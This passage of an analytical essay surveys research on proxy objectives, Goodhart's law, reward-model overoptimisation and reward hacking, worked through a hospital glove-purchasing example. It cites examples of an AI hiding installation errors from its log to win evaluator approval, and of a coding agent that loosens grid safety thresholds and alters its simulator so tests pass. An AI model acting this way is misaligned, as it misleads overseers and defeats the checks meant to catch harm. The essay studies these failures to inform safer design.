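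With *λ* = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent puts 8 units of effort into price and 2 into reliability, and the hospital loses 5 per cent of the ideal value. With *λ* = 0.9, the split is about 9.9 to 0.1 and the loss is 23 per cent. Even if the agent had no concern for the principal's interest, the hospital would lose only 29 per cent here, because the neglected outcome can't fall below zero.

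If the evaluation also scored reliability, with the same weight as price, the loss would disappear whatever *λ* was. The broader evaluation is therefore worth 5 per cent of the ideal value when *λ* is 0.5 and 23 per cent when it is 0.9. Wang and Huang describe better coverage and closer alignment as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. But they define this as a positive cross-derivative of the loss, which implies the opposite, that improving one is worth more when the other is poor, as in this example.

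### Does coverage fall as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools, such as search engines, databases and payment systems. Each tool adds at least one outcome to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With *T* tools, of which a fixed fraction *α* of pairs interact, there are at least

*T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2

outcomes. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 outcomes and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can afford to evaluate five outcomes per tool covers 91 per cent of them in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Coverage tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

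The arithmetic is right, but it depends on *α* staying constant. Wang and Huang defend this by noting that tools that never interact would offer no advantage in combination. That implies that some tools interact, but not that the number of interactions grows quadratically. If each tool interacts with only four others, 100 tools create 300 outcomes, and five evaluations per tool would more than cover them. A hospital that gives its program a tool for booking couriers may need to check how it works with the ordering system, but probably not with the translation software.

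The outcomes may not be independent either. A program that reads supplier documents carefully will probably get both the dosage and the expiry date right, so scoring one partly protects the other. Wang and Huang accept that such correlations reduce the distortion, although some remains unless the scored outcomes fully account for the unscored ones. Their model also fixes in advance which outcomes the evaluation covers. If evaluators instead chose a few at random after the work was done, an agent would have reason to attend to all of them. This would work only for outcomes that somebody has thought of and knows how to score.

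Connecting a new tool takes roughly the same effort each time, but testing it with every existing tool takes more effort as tools accumulate. Wang and Huang conclude from these costs that quadratic growth in evaluation spending is unsustainable, but they provide no spending data. They also assume that each evaluation has a minimum cost that doesn't fall as the system grows, which may not hold if testing is automated.

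Even if coverage does fall towards zero, the loss need not rise. Wang and Huang say the loss rises, citing their first proposition, but that proposition proves only that incomplete coverage causes some loss. The table extends the example with *λ* = 0.9 to more outcomes of equal value, with the evaluation still scoring only one of them.

| Outcomes | Share scored | Loss if the score's weight stays at 1 | Loss if its weight equals the number of outcomes |
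|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 23% | 26% |
| 11 | 9% | 42.5% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

If the weight on the score is fixed, the loss peaks at 11 outcomes and then falls, because the agent still has some concern for the principal's interest and the unscored outcomes become numerous enough to outweigh the scored one together. The loss keeps growing if the weight on the score increases as the work becomes more complex. That could happen when a developer trains a system on a single pass mark, however many things the system does.

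Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single overall judgement could cover everything. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled. But a score equal to the total value of all the outcomes would give their agent exactly the right incentives. Getting such a score depends on whether the evaluator can see every outcome and weigh it correctly, and an evaluator who never sees the torn gloves can't include them. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring quality on outcomes that the evaluation omits, but they do not report such an experiment.

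### When the agent can use up what nobody measures

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can at worst ignore an unscored outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lets the agent reduce unmeasured outcomes to free resources for measured ones, as the negotiator does by accepting worse gloves for a discount.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute has a minimum value. The principal gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing the proxy towards the highest value that resources allow. If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this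 need not be bad for the principal, because the gains in the other attributes may outweigh the losses.

Their main theorem identifies when fully optimising a proxy that omits some attributes must be bad for the principal. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states that the principal rates at *u* or higher is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it includes, and every attribute it omits, there is a floor for the omitted attribute low enough that full optimisation brings utility down to *u* or below. If the proxy only approaches its highest value from time to time, utility repeatedly returns to *u* or below but does not necessarily stay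 there.

"Arbitrarily low" therefore means that the eventual loss grows without limit as the floor drops, though it may be limited for any particular floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if utility and resource use are each a sum of one term per attribute, each attribute's marginal resource use stays above some positive minimum, and the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases and approaches zero.

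Suppose the hospital cares about savings, *x*, and reliability, *y*, measured so that limited resources require *x* + *y* ≤ 0. Let its utility be −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), so that each further unit of savings or reliability is worth less than the last. Savings start at −1 and reliability at 1, so utility is about −3.1. A program told only to increase savings at first raises utility, which reaches −2 when both are at zero. As the program continues, utility falls back to −3.1 when reliability reaches −1, then to −20 when reliability reaches −3 and −148 when it reaches −5. The decline stops when reliability reaches its floor.

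If the hospital's utility were *x* + *y*, the condition would fail, because a unit of savings would always make up for a unit of lost reliability. A program that wasted nothing could then pursue savings indefinitely without lowering utility. The danger comes from diminishing value combined with an omitted attribute that can fall far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, assuming that utility is concave, resource use is convex and both are smooth. In the first, the agent holds constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. In the second, the principal updates the proxy at regular intervals or switches the agent off. With the worst possible agent, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an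 omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy.

Updating the proxy helps if the agent never wastes resources. The principal includes in the proxy the attributes that currently add most to utility per unit of resources, and revises the selection before the agent has moved far. Each step then raises the principal's utility, provided that the agent moves slowly enough for the principal to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions. The gains stop once the best omitted attribute adds as much utility per unit of resources as those in the proxy.

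The remedies work better together. If the agent trades only between the attribute worth most per unit of resources and the one worth least, and holds all others constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

The updating remedies assume that the principal observes the whole state, including the attributes that the proxy omits. They therefore help a principal who can see what matters but can't write all of it into an instruction in advance. A hospital that inspects reliability every month could stop the program when both attributes reach zero. If nobody records torn gloves, the hospital won't know when to revise the proxy.

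### When the evaluator has to guess

People often judge work after seeing only part of it, and they fill in the rest from what they believe about the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In the paper's model, the evaluator prefers the example with the higher expected value given what the evaluator saw. If the training algorithm assumes the evaluator saw everything, it rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the evaluator.

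Two kinds of failure can result, both defined by comparing the trained behaviour with the best possible behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more on average, and the work looks better overall. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the work by less on average, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire hour with an adviser describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

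Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine observations, a policy that the feedback wrongly rates as best must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that the feedback doesn't rate as best. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive. The failures also depend on the evaluator not knowing exactly how the agent behaves. An evaluator who knew this and reasoned perfectly would judge the agent's average performance correctly, even without seeing the results.

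In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI system installs CUDA, software for running computations on Nvidia chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the system can keep error messages out of it. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 10, a reported failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, because the user will discover it later. Open reporting is then worth 2.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 1. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the system hid a failure (−8) or never tried to install it (0). The evaluator therefore values such a log at −4, and hiding errors appears to be worth 3, more than open reporting. An evaluator who thought a hidden failure more than 62.5 per cent likely would favour open reporting.

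More suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, the system installs NumPy, a Python library, and its ordinary log lists only errors, so an empty log may mean that the installation succeeded or that the system skipped it. The system can also produce a long log that shows the installation succeeded but wastes the reader's time. The table uses the same values for success and failure as the previous example and assumes that the long log reduces the value of a successful installation by 1.

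| | Ordinary log | Long log | Skip the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average value | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Apparent value if the evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Apparent value if the evaluator thinks silence means success 90% of the time | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The system learns to write long logs if the evaluator is suspicious and to skip the task if the evaluator is trusting. With these numbers, no level of trust makes the ordinary log look best, because the evaluator hears nothing afterward whether the system succeeded or did nothing.

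Telling the training algorithm what the evaluator saw and would have believed is a reliable fix only if no two meaningfully different sets of values would produce the same feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this condition is necessary even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator. Their NumPy example meets it, but their CUDA example does not, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. The feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, so the algorithm could still infer that suppressing errors is desirable.

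Lang and colleagues tried the repair with simulated evaluators in four versions of these examples. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected training found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes, in a CUDA case where the feedback remained ambiguous, to luck. They prove that where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In practice, people hold different beliefs and don't form a complete picture of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them, or combining many cheap partial evaluations with a few expensive complete ones.

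### When checking costs more than it saves

A principal may also leave an outcome unmeasured because checking it is too expensive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of checking will become the main limit on the value of AI. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of verifying the results depends on human time and experience. They note that the first widely used AI products produced conversation, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The risk is greatest when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

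Suppose a program prepares a hospital order for $1, and a person can check it for $20 and catch any mistake. If 5 per cent of orders contain a mistake that costs the hospital $300, the hospital pays an average of $16 for an unchecked order and $21 for a checked one, so it saves money by not checking. But if each mistake also costs patients $200, the average total cost of an unchecked order is $26, and checking would save money for the hospital and patients combined. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which firms gain from deploying unverified systems while others bear part of the risk. Jensen and Meckling's argument that a remaining loss can be efficient doesn't apply to costs that fall on outsiders.

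Cheaper automation lets a hospital generate more orders without enabling its staff to check more, although the comparison for a single order stays the same. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the experience that teaches people to check senior work. Their argument depends on verification staying expensive, which will vary by task. It takes little work to confirm that a program bought the right number of gloves, but much more to establish whether another supplier would have served patients better over five years.

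Using one AI system to check another would reduce the cost of checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of mistakes independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss the same mistakes, the second checker catches nothing new, and the hospital may trust the orders more because two systems approved them.

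## How hard optimisation weakens a correlation

A proxy can cover everything the principal values and still measure it with error. The harder someone searches for high scores, the more they select for error as well as value. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

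*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when picking the option with the highest proxy score also selects for luck. Suppose the hospital's buyer picks the supplier with the best delivery record last quarter. That record reflects both skill and chance, and the top supplier probably had more than its share of good luck, so its next quarter will probably be worse.

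*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches values far outside the range in which the correlation was observed. Suppose discounts of up to 15 per cent come from efficient suppliers whose gloves are as good as any. A purchasing program trained on such offers learns that a larger discount is better, and accepts 60 per cent off from a firm that is clearing recalled stock. The relationship between discount and value may have been curved all along, with a straight line fitting only the small discounts, or it may change abruptly at some point.

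*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone tries to advance a goal by changing a proxy that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. The hospital's records may show that suppliers with large orders deliver on time, because punctual suppliers win large orders. Giving a slow supplier a larger order won't speed up its deliveries.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a supplier learns that the hospital ranks offers by discount, it can raise its list prices before offering one. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the principal's own incentive causes the problem, as the bonus on discounts did. They call these cobra effects, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed the snakes.

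*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Both claims can be true. Suppose one supplier scores 3 points above average over a few deliveries and another scores 2 points above average over hundreds. If luck typically accounts for half of the first supplier's lead and a tenth of the second's, their expected true leads are 1.5 and 1.8. A buyer who makes this correction will choose the second supplier, but still won't know how lucky either one was.

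### A shortfall without harm

Suppose the true and recorded savings on suppliers' offers are jointly normal with correlation *r*. An offer whose recorded saving is one standard deviation above the mean has an expected true saving *r* standard deviations above the mean. If the buyer compares *n* offers and takes the one with the highest recorded saving, the expected true gain is therefore *r* times the expected recorded gain, with both measured in standard deviations. The table shows both gains in these units for *r* = 0.7.

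| Offers compared | Recorded gain | True gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

The shortfall grows as the search widens, but so does the true gain. With 100 offers, the chosen one still has about a 1 per cent chance of being worse than average.

The gap looks larger in dollars. If the recorded saving is the true saving plus an independent error, and true savings have a standard deviation of $1,000, recorded savings have a standard deviation of about $1,430. The best-looking of 100 offers then has a recorded saving about $3,580 above the average, but a true saving only about $1,755 above it. A hospital that budgets on the recorded figure will, on average, save less than it planned, although it was right to take the offer.

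Among the 1 per cent of offers with the highest recorded savings, the correlation falls to 0.29, because their scores are close together and error accounts for much of the difference between them. Yet the true value of these offers is still 1.87 standard deviations above average. A weaker correlation among the best-scoring options therefore does not prove that selecting them does harm.

### How the tails of the error matter

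Whether selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a proxy equal to the true value plus an error, and examines the correlation between proxy and true value among the options with the highest proxy scores. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further optimisation is harmful. These results assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the power-law distributions have finite variance.

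| True value | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero very slowly; true value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero; true value levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; true value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
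| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative |

Suppose the error is exponential and averages 0.1. The overall correlation between score and true value is 0.94, but among the top 10 per cent of scores it is exactly zero, and the average true value stays at 0.90 however much more selective the buyer becomes. This is because an exponential error that exceeds a given amount does so by 0.1 on average, whatever that amount is. Within the top 10 per cent, a higher score therefore gives the buyer no more information about an option's true value.

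If errors follow a power law, the average amount by which they exceed a required minimum grows with that minimum. Suppose an option must score at least 10 to qualify, and errors that meet a large minimum exceed it by half that minimum on average. An option with a true value of 0.9 needs an error of at least 9.1, and its average score if it qualifies is 14.55. An option with a true value of 0.2 needs an error of at least 9.8, and its average score if it qualifies is 14.9. Among qualifying options, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

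Even then, if the error is independent of the true value, selection does no worse on average than a random choice, because a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cutoff. The harm is the loss of gains that a gentler selection would have kept.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from the heavy-tailed cases that selecting a fraction of options smaller than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half the options at *r* = 0.9 and 14 per cent at *r* = 0.99. The warning is far too strict when errors are normal. At *r* = 0.7 it would rule out any selection, although picking the best of 100 normally distributed offers gains 1.76 standard deviations.

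### When the worst options have the largest errors

A proxy's error often depends on the true value. A supplier can offer a low price by making gloves too thin, so the purchasing record overstates the saving most for the worst purchases. If a hospital can get 100 offers for a carton of gloves and only one is misleading in this way, an agent that searches for the lowest price is likely to choose that one.

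| Number of offers | Recorded saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | $10 | $10 |
| 20 | $20 | $20 |
| 9 | $30 | $30 |
| 1 | $40 | −$20 |

The correlation between recorded and true savings is 0.83 across all 100 offers but −1 among the ten with the highest recorded savings. A buyer who picks one offer at random saves $9.50 on average. A buyer who draws ten at random and picks the one with the highest recorded savings saves about $21 on average. That average falls to $17 with 25 offers and $5 with 50. A buyer who compares all 100 always picks the bad gloves and loses $20.

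El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when a proxy's error depends on the true value, selecting harder on the proxy can lower the average true value of the selected options without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker for worse options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system in which the user's stated tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows how feedback from users can produce the problem without anyone designing it.

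Dependence alone is not enough to cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and found that jointly normal values and errors remain safe if the true value varies more than the error. The true value then rises without limit as the cutoff rises, even though the correlation among top scores falls to zero. They call this the benign form of the law. If *a* is the variance of the true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the average true value above a high cutoff *m* is approximately

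*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The covariance between the true value and the proxy is *a* + *c*, and the condition on the variances makes it positive. In the jointly normal case, a proxy that is positively correlated with the true value overall therefore doesn't become harmful at its highest values.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find harm in an example with a heavy-tailed error. The true value is exponential with an average of 1, the error follows a power law, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. As the cutoff rises, the average true value falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Among options whose error is at least ten times the smallest possible, the average true value is 0.01 if the error's density falls with the cube of its size, and 0.001 if it falls with the fourth power.

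This kind of harm can stay hidden for a long time. With the fourth power and a smallest error of 0.1, the overall correlation is above 0.99. Options that score above 20 have an average true value of only about 0.4, but just one option in eight million scores that high. A buyer who compares a hundred offers will almost certainly not see one, but a program that searches billions of combinations of suppliers, quantities and dates will find many.

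### Overoptimised reward models

The rise and fall of the glove savings resembles the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

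They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed

*d*(*A* − *Bd*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(*A* − *B* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *A* and *B* depend on the proxy and the method. With illustrative values of *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.25, best-of-*n* reaches its peak at *d* = 2, when *n* is about 150, and loses the whole gain at *d* = 4, when *n* is about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

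Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the decline. Making the optimised model larger had little effect, though they tried only two sizes. They showed that normal, independent errors would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, so such errors could not explain the fall. They attributed it mainly to the extremal mechanism, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models could. The gold model also did not capture any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want.

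These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and later work has extended and qualified the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-*n* and similar methods. Such a proof must rely on an assumption about the errors, because best-of-*n* never produces a decline on average when they are jointly normal.

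Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the common practice of penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. If the proxies Gao and colleagues used also have light tails, the decline they found probably came from errors that depend on the true value, as in the glove example.

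Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let *K* be the permitted divergence from the original model, *N* the number of comparisons in the training data, *s* the standard deviation of true reward and *p* the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. In their model, where the answers' true rewards are independent and normal, the gain is at most

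*s*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pN*)).

The reason is close to the best-of-*n* arithmetic. *N* comparisons cover at most 2*N* answers and give no information about the rest, so the most the system can do is pick the best of those 2*N*. With *p* = 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 9 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller *K* wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. They tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Their theory explains the levelling off better than the fall, because the proxy they construct to approach the ceiling keeps its gain however large *K* becomes.

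### How much a safe proxy has to convey

An agent far more capable than these models could search a much larger set of outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before such an agent can maximise it safely. They assume that rewards depend only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and picks the policy that earns the most proxy reward.

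They call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold *V*, which lies between the levels expected from two robots. The first acts at random, with no information about its environment or what its designer wants. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and skilfully maximises a randomly chosen reward. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, which would probably be far worse.

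Let *v* be the average true reward from maximising the best reward function chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* now be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. To keep performance at *V* or above, the proxy must contain at least

*D*/*p* bits of information about the true reward,

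where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that does so with probability *v*. If *V* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, and if *p* is one in a billion, it needs 4 billion. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

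Dividing by *p* raises the requirement so much because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy therefore has to rank outcomes so that a safe one usually comes first among those within reach, rather than just name one safe outcome.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

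The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. It also assumes that rewards are independent of which outcomes are possible. Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that the requirement may remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If instead a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, at least one would be possible 63 per cent of the time. With the same *D*, the requirement would then fall from 4 million bits to about six. Real outcomes lie somewhere between being possible only together and being possible independently, and the theorem doesn't show where.

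An agent with limited capability can do well with a much poorer proxy. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and favours those with higher proxy rewards, subject to a penalty for moving far from the mixture. They prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation will beat the uninformed policies, provided those policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. In the glove example, comparing ten offers is better than choosing at random, even though comparing all 100 leads to a loss. The proof shows that a suitable level of optimisation exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

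### The record of proxies that worked

A sceptic could object that people have long optimised hard for many imperfect proxies while outcomes improved. Businesses, for instance, have pursued profit for generations, and many of their customers now get better and cheaper goods.

The tail results allow for such success. Normally distributed errors never make a positively correlated proxy harmful, and if a few suppliers are much better than the rest and recording errors are modest, those suppliers will get the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues also measured light tails, which supports the sceptic, but they warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice and that future rewards may have them.

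In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue the opposite, that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under intense optimisation, because errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. They add that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, so a second gap remains even if the objective is right. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

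The claim about the default goes beyond the evidence. Normal errors are not a rare special case, since the sum of many small independent errors tends to be close to normal. But the claim about the breaking point is hard to dispute. Suppose many hospitals each draw ten of the 100 glove offers. About nine in ten will not see the misleading offer. Their records will show a perfect match between recorded and true savings, so they could not tell from those records that comparing all 100 offers is risky.

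Improvement is also a weak test of whether someone has pushed a proxy too far. A hospital that compares 25 offers saves $17 on average, while one that chooses at random saves $9.50. Its managers could truthfully report that the system had improved purchasing, even though the hospital would save $4 more by comparing only ten offers.

People also revise their proxies when they see harm. The hospital would stop buying gloves that tear, and customers and regulators often force businesses to change what they pursue. Marklund and colleagues derive their requirement for an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They expect continually updating the objective to help but leave open when it would avert catastrophe.

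A good record is therefore evidence only for the amount of searching that produced it. A hospital that replaces its buyer with a program able to compare a thousand times as many offers can't rely on the buyer's record. The hospital can instead widen the search in stages and, at each stage, inspect the gloves from the highest-scoring orders, because a reversal would show up there first. This works if the hospital can recover from the first bad order.

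## What a correlation guarantees when behaviour stays familiar

The less an agent's behaviour changes, the better its record predicts its future results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this observation into a theorem. The theorem gives the least a principal can gain when an agent pursues a proxy, given the correlation *r* and how far the agent's behaviour departs from behaviour the principal already knows. It assumes nothing about the tails of the proxy's error.

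### Hacking relative to a base policy

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, which they call the base policy. A traffic engineer who uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys is thinking of how people usually drive.

A policy's *occupancy measure* describes how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, *μ*(*s*, *a*) is (1 − *γ*) times the expected sum of *γᵗ* over every step *t* at which the agent is in situation *s* and takes action *a*. The values of *μ* add up to 1. A policy's discounted average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of *μ*(*s*, *a*) times the reward for taking *a* in *s*, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average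 reward.

A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 across situations and actions drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. It is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes unreasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The proxy and the true reward can still differ by any amount away from the base policy's behaviour.

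In the previous section's glove example, suppose the base policy is to buy one of the 100 offers at random, which saves $9.50 on average. The recorded saving is then a hackable proxy, because a buyer who maximises it always picks the bad gloves and loses $20. A buyer who compares 25 offers isn't hacking by this definition, because he does better than the random choice.

### The bound

Chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It is the sum, over every situation and action, of the squared difference between the two occupancy measures divided by the base policy's share. It also equals the average ratio of the new policy's share to the base policy's, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action in each situation, minus 1. If a buyer used to divide orders equally between two suppliers and now uses only one, that supplier's share has doubled,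 so *χ*² is 2 − 1 = 1.

Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)).

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts *r* times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − *r*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √*χ*². The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²) to the proxy gain. The rest of the proxy gain is *r* times the true gain, so dividing by *r* gives the bound.

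For a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is as follows.

| | *χ*² = 1 | *χ*² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 0.27 | −1.46 |

A negative number means that the agent may have made things worse. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/*r*. The proxy gain can't exceed √*χ*², so the guarantee is at most 0.63√*χ*² when *r* is 0.9 and 0.27√*χ*² when *r* is 0.5.

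Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that fits the correlation. With *g* now standing for the proxy gain, it is

true gain ≥ *rg* − √((1 − *r*²)(*χ*² − *g*²)).

At *g* = 1 and *χ*² = 1, this bound guarantees 0.9 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *r* is 0.5, instead of 0.63 and 0.27. Both bounds reach zero when *χ*² = *g*²/(1 − *r*²). For a proxy gain of *g* = 1, that is 5.3 when *r* is 0.9 and 1.3 when *r* is 0.5.

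The glove offers, where *r* is 0.83, show how well the bounds track what happens.

| Offers compared | *χ*² | Least saving (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Least saving (Liu and colleagues) | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | $17 | $18 | $21 |
| 25 | 10.7 | $13 | $14 | $17 |
| 50 | 26.8 | $4 | $4 | $5 |
| 100 | 99 | −$23 | −$20 | −$20 |

Both bounds guarantee a saving of more than $9.50 with 10 or 25 offers. Neither does with 50, where the actual saving is below $9.50. With all 100, the sharper bound is exact, because the proxy's whole error comes from the one offer that the buyer picks.

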